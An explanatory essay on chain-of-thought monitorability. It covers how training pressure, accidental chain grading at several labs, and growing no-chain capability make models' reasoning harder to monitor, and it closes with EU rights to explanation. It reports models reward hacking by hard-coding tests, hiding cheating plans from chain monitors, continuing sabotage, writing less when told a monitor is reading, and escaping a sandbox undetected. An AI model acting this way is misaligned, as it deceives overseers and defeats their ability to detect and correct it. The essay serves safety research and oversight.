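Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a coding task that it can't solve properly. In four, it fails honestly and scores 0. In the other six, it cheats by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results, and scores 1. Four of the six cheating attempts state the plan to cheat in their chains of thought, and two don't. DeepSeek's formula for R1, which compares each attempt with its group, gives all six cheating attempts an advantage of +0.82 and the honest failures −1.22. Training therefore makes cheating more common, but doesn't favour chains that hide the plan over chains that state it.

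Now suppose a grader reads the chains and takes the point away whenever it finds a plan to cheat. The four open cheats drop to 0, while the two silent ones keep their point. The silent cheats get an advantage of +2.0, and everything else gets −0.5. The developer will see fewer and fewer plans to cheat and may conclude that the model is improving.

The penalty works better if the model sometimes solves the task honestly. An honest solution also earns a reward of 1, so training makes it more likely, and the model may end up cheating less. The danger is greatest on tasks where the model can score only by cheating.

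A company can create this pressure without looking for cheating, for example by grading a chain for tone or confidence because customers will read it. If a grader marks down hesitant chains, the model learns to write fewer doubts, whether or not its answers become more reliable. OpenAI used this argument to justify hiding o1's chain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares an ungraded chain to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes as "thought crimes".

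### OpenAI's penalty experiment

In a 2025 monitoring study by Baker and colleagues, OpenAI added a monitor's assessment of a model's chain of thought to the training reward, so the model lost reward when its chain revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention from the monitor.

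*Monitorability Is Trainable* includes a similar small experiment, in which researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs that passed visible tests while evading a monitor of its chain of thought. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. At the checkpoint they chose to study, 86.3% of the programs cheated and 11.2% were genuine solutions. A monitor that read only the chains caught 1.4% of the cheats.

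The researchers picked this checkpoint because it often cheated and hid the cheating, so the figures show how far concealment can go rather than its usual extent. The chain often described a general solution while the program contained hard-coded answers to the tests. An auditor who had both the chain and the program could still notice the mismatch.

### The accident at Google

Google found a similar effect in a small training run that it had not set up to study the question. It had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The run played no part in any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the account from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

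Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the chains, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% measures a fall in suspicious vocabulary, not in the number of openly discussed shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. On that assumption, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by about a tenth. An auditor who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less, but a monitor that read the chains more carefully could still have found nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

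Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the chains. The wording stayed roughly constant during that run, which is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording in the other one. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in cheating, because a model can also learn more shortcuts from ordinary rewards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

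### Anthropic's repeated errors

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed chains of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected two released models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, without anyone noticing. The error was confined to tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

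Graders had seen models' chains of thought before. A separate error exposed the chains in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. Graders also saw chains from the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

The grader could see the chain in 8% of episodes. That figure doesn't show how often the chain changed the score, because a grader may ignore text it wasn't instructed to judge.

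Some of Mythos Preview's later test results look like the damage one would fear from the training error. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes a test in which the model took over a task where earlier actions had begun to undermine a research project. An early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its outputs were much more likely to be inconsistent with its chain of thought. But Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained with the same error, so the error alone can't easily explain why Mythos Preview did worse.

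Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. But he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He suspects Claude doesn't separate its chain sharply from its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer, so that rewards on the answer also shape the chain.

Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic could have found the larger error with little effort. Someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of all the grader's inputs contained a chain, the probability of finding none in the sample would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99% of the time. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the chain and checks whether the score changes.

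Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It speculates that many teams built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It acknowledges that Anthropic's assessment of the model's risks relied little on the chain, so protecting it was not a top priority.

### OpenAI's disclosure and Redwood's review

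Redwood's article on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed the same kind of mistake. It had built a system to detect chain grading, run it on past training, and found that graders had received the chains of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of attempts.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its report on accidentally grading chains of thought during training, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes several checks that OpenAI made. In one, graders that could see the chain agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't see it, with slightly different instructions, agreed with each other. Seeing the chain therefore had no easily measurable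 effect on the scores.

OpenAI also applied Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found the score unaffected. In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on chains and looked for changes in properties such as how confident they sounded. It found no changes with the amounts of training it tried, even though all but one experiment had more affected samples than any released model.

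These results are consistent with Google's. A grader that penalises shortcuts is likely to give a lower score when the chain admits one, whereas the chains that OpenAI's graders saw seem to have had little effect on their scores. How much the score depends on the chain matters as much as how many chains the grader can read.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood broadly agreed, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining concern is about rare statements that the checks could miss.

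For example, suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That would be 0.1% of the 1.5% of attempts affected, or 15 per million (Redwood's figure of 150 is an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in the rest of its reasoning or its monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

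Even a rare effect can reach many tokens because these training runs are so large. Redwood supposes a run of ten trillion tokens in which 1.5% of attempts have a grader that changes its verdict because of the chain 1% of the time. The chain would then affect the reward on about 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule out an effect of this size, because two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway.

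Even in Redwood's unfavourable scenario, the chain would probably still reveal a damaging plan when the model tried to carry it out, but it would no longer give early warning of the model's goals. Someone who monitors an agent's work would therefore lose less than an auditor who reads chains before release to check for dangerous aims.

Readers also have to take some of OpenAI's statements on trust. OpenAI did not publish how much reinforcement learning it used, a commercially sensitive figure, so outsiders cannot calculate how much pressure the chains were under. Redwood judges the post reasonable if OpenAI's unsupported statements are correct, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure.

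### Spillover from rewards on the answer

Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental chain grading, because a company could prevent it completely and still end up with misleading chains. The same model writes the chain and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that training can make a model's chain less revealing even when the grader sees only the answer. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking chains too. Second, each token depends on the text before it, so a chain that sounds responsible makes a responsible-sounding answer more likely. Suppose a sales bot sometimes plans in its chain to exaggerate a product's benefits. The grader rejects the answers that follow more often than it rejects answers that follow chains about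 being fair to the customer, so training strengthens the chains about fairness. Eventually the bot may write about fairness and then exaggerate in a way the grader misses. The paper introduces a remedy for each problem, and together they gave better combinations of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* cites a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which a model learned concealment from rewards on its outputs and carried it over to tasks it had not seen.

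Other training choices can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks where they could cheat. In some runs, the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model's text close to what it would have written before training. A model trained with this penalty learned to cheat while its chain described solving the problem properly, possibly because the original model rarely wrote about cheating and the penalty discouraged such sentences. If so, a standard setting for keeping training stable can encourage a misleading chain even when no grader reads it.

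Training on documents about monitoring can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Haskins and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. They then added documents describing a monitor that reads chains and threatens to shut the model down if it finds reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and they applied no reward to the chain. The model kept denying defects, but its strategy became harder to see in the chain.

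Companies also train new models partly on text from older ones, so faults that began as accidents may carry over. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that model-generated data and reinforcement learning can both increase chain controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain when told to.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on correct answers can also make chains easier to monitor, with no reward for that purpose. The gains were negligible on tasks that were too hard, and training with longer texts could reduce them even when it improved performance. The paper suggests that training narrows the model to fewer, more predictable ways of reasoning. But when chains were easier to monitor, the answers often drew less on them, as measured by the model's internal attention. A monitor may therefore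 get better at predicting the model's behaviour from the chain even if the answer depends less on it.

### Rewarding chains that predict the output

Korbak and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* goes further and proposes a separate training stage to improve monitorability. The obvious method would be to reward a chain whenever a monitor uses it to judge correctly. According to the paper, MacDermott and colleagues tried this in 2025, with limited and inconsistent gains. The method also requires the developer to know beforehand which behaviour to look for.

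The paper instead rewards each chain for carrying information about the output that follows, whatever that output is. The model attempts a question several times, which gives a group of chains and outputs. The training software then calculates how probable the model would find each output after its own chain, and after each of the other chains in the group:

reward = [log P(output | question, own chain) − log(average of P(output | question, chain) over all chains in the group)] ÷ number of tokens in the output

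Suppose the group has four chains and the output is a single token. The output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.3. The reward is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.10. If the chain had contained only "I need to think about this carefully", the output might have had the same probability after all four chains, and the reward would have been zero.

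The average of this reward over many attempts estimates mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the output when the question is already known. The researchers cap the reward so that chains in the most informative quarter of each group gain nothing from being more informative, which concentrates training on the less informative chains.

A model could also raise this reward by inventing a private code, such as beginning its chain with "Well" whenever it was about to hard-code the tests. The chain would then predict the output perfectly, but only for the model. To discourage this, the researchers limit how far the model's output after a given chain may differ from what the original model would have written after the same chain. Giving "Well" a new meaning would count against that limit.

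They used the method on the Qwen model that had learned to cheat and hide it. For comparison, they also trained it with a reward for longer chains and, separately, with the new reward but without the limit.

| Qwen model | Programs that cheat | Genuine solutions | Cheats caught from the chain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New training | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
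| Reward for longer chains | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| New training without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

With the full method, the share of programs containing cheats that escaped the monitor fell from about 85% to about 17%. Longer chains don't explain this, because the reward for length made chains just as long, yet the monitor still missed nearly all the cheats. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less often. When the researchers swapped chains between the old and new models, they found that the old model would also have written correct code after most of the new model's chains. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

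The method worked better on the model trained on Haskins and colleagues' documents to hide defects. Before the new training, this model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a faulty product, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. Afterwards, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to keep its chains short, as a company might do to save money. On hard science questions, this lowered its score for legibility and coverage, based on Emmons and colleagues' scales, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. That recovery is less than 0.2 points, though scores from three different judge models all improved. A reward for longer chains did about as well, so the new training had less of an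 advantage here.

The researchers also tried the method on models they had not damaged first. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors that read part of a chain from a small DeepSeek model became better at predicting whether the reply would be unsafe. One monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on the first set and by about five points on each of the others. The chains did not get longer. But their measured influence on the outcome did not increase on these sets, so the monitors' success is not evidence that the model relied more on its chains. The gain seems to come partly from consistency, since fewer chains contained a plan to comply that the model then abandoned.

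### Does this avoid the problem of the penalty?

The new reward avoids the main fault of the 2025 penalty because it doesn't punish a model for revealing something bad in its chain. If a model is going to cheat, a chain that describes the cheat makes the output more predictable, so it gets a higher reward than a chain that describes a genuine solution. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to fool a particular one.

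A model might satisfy the reward just by copying its final answer into the chain, so the researchers removed the copies they could detect and retested the monitors. The gains hardly changed. They also found no meaningful increase in chain controllability on science questions after accounting for longer chains.

A very consistent fault could still remain hidden under this formula, which compares each chain with others for the same question and so rewards only information about what varies between attempts. If a model hard-codes the tests in the same way every time, all its chains predict the output equally well and receive no reward, whether or not they mention the cheat.

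The reward also doesn't depend on whether the chain reveals the model's motives. A chain that describes in detail how a program will fool the tests predicts the program well, even if it never says that this is cheating. Similarly, a chain can predict the recommendation of a particular clinic without mentioning the instruction to favour it. Users therefore can't rely on this training to reveal the real reason for an answer.

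The monitor may also be unable to use what the chain contains. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same approach, proves that some mutual information between chain and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The limit on changed meanings makes a private code harder to develop but does not rule one out, and it would do nothing about a code the model already had.

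*Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open how well the gains survive further training or a model's deliberate attempts to evade monitoring. If a company applied the method and then resumed ordinary reinforcement learning, the old pressures could return. The method is also harder to use on agents, because sampling and scoring alternative continuations takes more computation with every step an agent takes.

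## Measurements of how the chain changes from one model generation to the next

Even if a developer never grades the chain of thought, its next model's chain may reveal less. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why monitors could learn so much from chains at the time: models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they were bad at leaving things out even when told to. Researchers now measure the first property as no-chain capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and the second as chain controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain when told to. Both were much higher in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

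### Solving problems without writing

METR found that chains nearly always revealed a model's use of a clue if the model had to reason in writing to use it, while easier clues could leave no trace. As models become more capable without a chain, they need written reasoning for fewer tasks. For example, one model might need twenty lines of reasoning to find a loophole in a contract. If a later model can find it without writing any reasoning, someone reading its chain may learn nothing about how it did so.

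Researchers often express how capable a model is without a chain of thought as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long a person would need for each, and make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate against that time and find where it crosses 50%. A model that solves 80% of five-minute problems, 50% of 30-minute problems and 20% of three-hour problems has a horizon of 30 minutes. The 30 minutes measures how difficult the problems are by how long a person would need, since the model answers immediately.

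OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports UK AISI's estimates, based on competition mathematics, of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published newer figures in December in the report by Taylor and colleagues. According to 凤凰网, Astra could solve problems that take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. AISI had warned in September that Astra's training data might have included some of the problems, which would inflate its score.

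*Think Fast*, an earlier project, measured how well models perform a broader set of tasks without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports Astra's results on 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks, which include puzzles, science and programming. OpenAI doesn't let customers turn Astra's reasoning off, so the researchers set the effort to "low" and told the model to begin its reply with the answer. With this setup, Astra used no reasoning tokens.

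Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which made its horizon hard to estimate. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes.

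A reader questioned the imaginary benchmarks. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long tasks without writing. That seems reasonable, but the estimate depends on how many imaginary benchmarks they add. With one, the median is over an hour, and with twenty, it is between 13 and 28 minutes. The agreement with AISI's figure therefore supports the estimate less than it seems to. Still, the rise since GPT-5.5 is also clear in the raw scores. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

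The horizon also depends on the required success rate. Raising that rate from 50% to 80% reduces Astra's horizon with the imaginary benchmarks from about 19 minutes to 1.5. An auditor therefore can't conclude that Astra could reliably work out a 40-minute plan without writing any of it down.

The researchers also added a meaningless list of numbers, counting upwards, to the prompt. With 500 numbers, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The model in Lanham and colleagues' 2023 study had gained nothing from dots in place of its chain. Astra can evidently use extra tokens for computation even when the text is unrelated to the problem, so a chain can improve an answer without its words describing how.

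### Perplexity and no-chain capability

No-chain capability seems to come partly from the ordinary progress of base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers measure how well a base model predicts real text by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the text's perplexity is about 2.8, the same as if the model had chosen among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. If the model had predicted every token with certainty, the perplexity would be 1.

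In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain. The first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can't easily build a better base model without also reducing its need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI concluded from its results on no-chain capability and controllability that models will become harder to monitor through their chains as they become more intelligent.

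### Controlling the chain on request

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, introduced a test of controllability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain, such as to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains that follow the instruction. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The chains often mentioned that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, reports that models controlled their answers much better than their chains.

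Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer or had more reinforcement learning. In one small open model, reinforcement learning cut the score to less than a tenth of what it had been. OpenAI considered the low scores reassuring, since a model that can't follow simple instructions about its chain might also struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor. But OpenAI didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

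Six months later, the scores had risen sharply. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. AISI's test gave 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. Sol's two results show how much a score depends on the test, but Astra scored far higher than Sol on both. AISI also found that models have less control over longer chains. According to 凤凰网, AISI's December report says that recent models still struggle to leave something out of a chain that runs to tens of thousands of words.

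OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short chains are easier to control. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, argues that this understates the change, because Astra also needs fewer tokens for the same work. Matching lengths is the right way to measure how well a model can control its chain, but a monitor has to read whatever Astra writes on a given task, which is shorter and so easier for Astra to control.

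The commentary quotes Korbak, who works at OpenAI, as saying that controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. He also said that controllability was strongly correlated with no-chain capability across a few generations. This correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two abilities that improve with each release will be correlated.

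OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A controllability test covers only a few kinds of instruction, and it shows whether a model can follow a user's instruction about its chain, not whether it would hide something without being told to. A low controllability score doesn't guarantee an informative chain either, because training that penalises admissions can remove them without making the model better at following instructions. No-chain capability is also an imperfect measure because a model that could answer without a chain may still write out its reasoning. AISI therefore made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

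### What monitors can still learn from Astra

OpenAI also measured monitorability directly, using tests like those Guan and colleagues designed. Monitors that read only the chain did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and at medium effort they did worse on almost all the tests. OpenAI found that most of the decline came from shorter chains, including more that were empty or nearly so. When it compared longer chains of matched length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including the impossible coding tasks. But customers choose an effort level rather than a chain length, so Astra's chains at medium effort will usually be the shorter, less informative kind.

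A chain can be short without concealing anything, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct in writing. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) calls the idea that Astra hides its chain a rumour.

Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because Astra's chains were less informative than Sol's on two tests even when they were long. In one, the diagnosis test that included the patient's own guess, the guess influenced Astra's diagnoses, but the chain gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the guess more often than Sol's did, so a patient who read only the answer was more likely to learn of its influence, though an auditor who read only the chain was less likely to.

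According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability fell mainly on tests where the model might have a reason to hide its thinking. The patient's guess is a poor example, because a model trying to hide the guess's influence probably wouldn't mention the guess in its answer. Another OpenAI test gives more reason to suspect that Astra hides its thinking. Researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system, and the chain-only monitor caught every successful attack. When they also mentioned that a monitor was reading the chain, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some attacks, although they hadn't asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught them all.

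Astra's chain still revealed what the model was doing when it needed the chain for a long calculation. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol programming work and told them to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem at the same time. Astra could solve the problems, which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, but a monitor with access to the chain and the actions always detected this. Partly because of this result, OpenAI thinks evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The commentary objects that a model can use its chain for part of a plan without writing down the incriminating part, just as a conspirator can safely note train times in a diary that the police will read. The mathematics test doesn't answer this objection, because the calculation itself was forbidden and the monitor was set up to look for it.

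AISI also found that it could generally understand Astra's chains, but they were more compressed than those of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and phrases with unclear meaning were more common. Preliminary evidence suggested that the chains become less legible in the later turns of a long task. Customers don't receive these chains, and AISI found the summaries unreliable, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

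Auditors can also monitor actions, which partly makes up for a less informative chain. Action-only monitors scored higher with Astra than with Sol, although OpenAI attributes some of the gain to faults in the tests and some to Astra being worse at hiding a violation it had been told to commit. AISI's December results were less encouraging. In a simulation, models tried to break out of a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused the task in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

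Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The difficulty of monitoring them makes it harder to establish that they are safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain, it could have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would explain some of the drop. Results based directly on what a model did are more reliable evidence of improvement.

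### The dispute over recurrent depth

Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times for each token instead of once. For example, a model with 60 layers could run the middle 20 three times, making 100 layer passes. This would let it do more successive steps of computation between one token and the next, without producing any text from those extra steps for a monitor to read.

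The report alarmed researchers because a developer could keep adding loops until the model barely needed a chain. Before reading the system card, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that this "may be the single worst development" for AI safety so far. He mainly worried that OpenAI would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in their activations. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the dispute had co-written the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. According to The Information, that paper had cited research on a technique similar to Astra's.

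Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This depth is the length of the longest sequence of calculations behind a single token in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. If GPT-4's depth were 100 steps, Astra's would be at most 200.

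Pachocki's statement rules out the most extreme fears, because a model that looped through its whole stack a hundred times would far exceed that limit. Some of the critics said they were relieved. One researcher had already compared a small amount of looping to adding more layers, which developers have always done. But Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model, rather than with GPT-5.6 Sol, so his figure doesn't show how much the depth changed between Sol and Astra, the two models whose monitorability OpenAI compared. Outsiders also can't check the figure, because they don't have the models' weights.

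### Competing explanations for the decline

OpenAI has documented the decline in monitorability, and both OpenAI and AISI have measured the rise in controllability. AISI and the outside researchers agree that models' capability without a chain of thought rose steeply, but not on exactly how much. The cause of these changes is much less certain.

Korbak attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture changes or direct pressure on the chain. The link between perplexity and no-chain capability gives this explanation some support. In a passage quoted in the commentary, Pachocki also mentions better pretraining and adds two other causes: models are becoming better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, and that reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other models. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which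 makes the boundary it tries to keep around the chain less clear.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability explains much of the change, but not all of it. Based on Astra's general ability, it would have predicted a no-chain horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Such a large surprise is a reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't identify one. Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, and problems Astra had already seen may have inflated AISI's figure.

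The commentary suggests several possible explanations besides recurrent depth. OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the chain, as Anthropic did, or changed the training data, which may now include many accounts of companies monitoring chains. No direct evidence from Astra supports these guesses. The case for recurrent depth is somewhat stronger. According to the commentary, OpenAI says that Astra uses a limited amount of recurrent depth and that this has a small effect on monitorability. OpenAI's November study also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain, but that general result doesn't show how much difference the architecture made to Astra.

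If a particular design choice caused most of the decline, OpenAI could reverse that choice and other companies could avoid it. If the decline comes from better base models, every company that improves its models will face it. Pachocki leans towards the second explanation, and wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain monitoring "is progressively diminishing". OpenAI is investigating other methods, including monitors that read a model's activations.

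A more direct test would be to train two models on the same data with the same methods, one with the loops and one without, and compare them at equal general ability. If the looped model could do much more without a chain, the architecture would be a major cause. OpenAI could run this experiment at a smaller scale, though the result might not hold for a model of Astra's size.

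## Laws and proposals on who may read the reasoning

Only OpenAI could run that comparison, and in most cases so far, companies have decided who reads their models' chains. Legislators can take away some of that control by giving people a right to an explanation when a model's output counts against them, letting a regulator or outside evaluator examine the model, or making the company keep records for later investigations. The European Union has rules on all three, but none gives ordinary users a general right to read a raw chain.

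### The right to an explanation

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court clarified this right in a 2025 case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer the contract because the credit reference agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by not explaining the assessment. Another court, which had been asked to enforce that decision, then asked the EU court what the agency had to tell her.

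According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a credit agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that a customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because that is not a concise and intelligible explanation. A chain of thought would also fall short of this standard if it described a different procedure from the one the model followed.

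Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*).

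The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions an employee makes on the basis of a model's output. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, this will probably limit Article 86's practical effect.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the new timetable, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed rules. It does list the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A customer could reply that the Act's annex already lists credit assessment, and that legislators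 left Article 86 in force. A court may have to settle this, but the GDPR right applies in the meantime.

### A refused loan

Suppose Ana asks her bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank gives her file to a reasoning model, which recommends refusing the loan, and a loan officer follows the recommendation. According to the summary of the model's reasoning, the repayments would take up too much of her income. Ana asks for an explanation, and the bank considers sending her the summary.

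Article 86 gives Ana a claim against the bank, not against the company that made the model. If the model is closed, the bank has no raw chain to send her. With an open-weight model, the bank could send her the chain, but it might omit the real cause, as chains did when an applicant's name affected a hiring decision.

The bank can look for the real cause by changing one detail in the file at a time and running the model 100 times on each version. The results might look like this:

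| Change to Ana's file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| Monthly income raised from €2,400 to €2,900 | 88 |
| Postcode changed to a richer district | 31 |

In this invented example, the postcode matters far more than the income. If Ana received only the chain, she might spend a year trying to earn more and then be refused again. She also wouldn't know that she might have grounds to complain of discrimination. The table is much closer to what the Court suggested, because it shows her how different data would have changed the result. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively, and Ana could use the table to do that.

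The bank could afford the tests if it ran them only when a customer complained. A file with 20 details would take 2,000 runs. At 5.9 cents each, the price worked out earlier for a sample reply at GPT-6 Astra's rates, the runs would cost about $120, plus the cost of the input.

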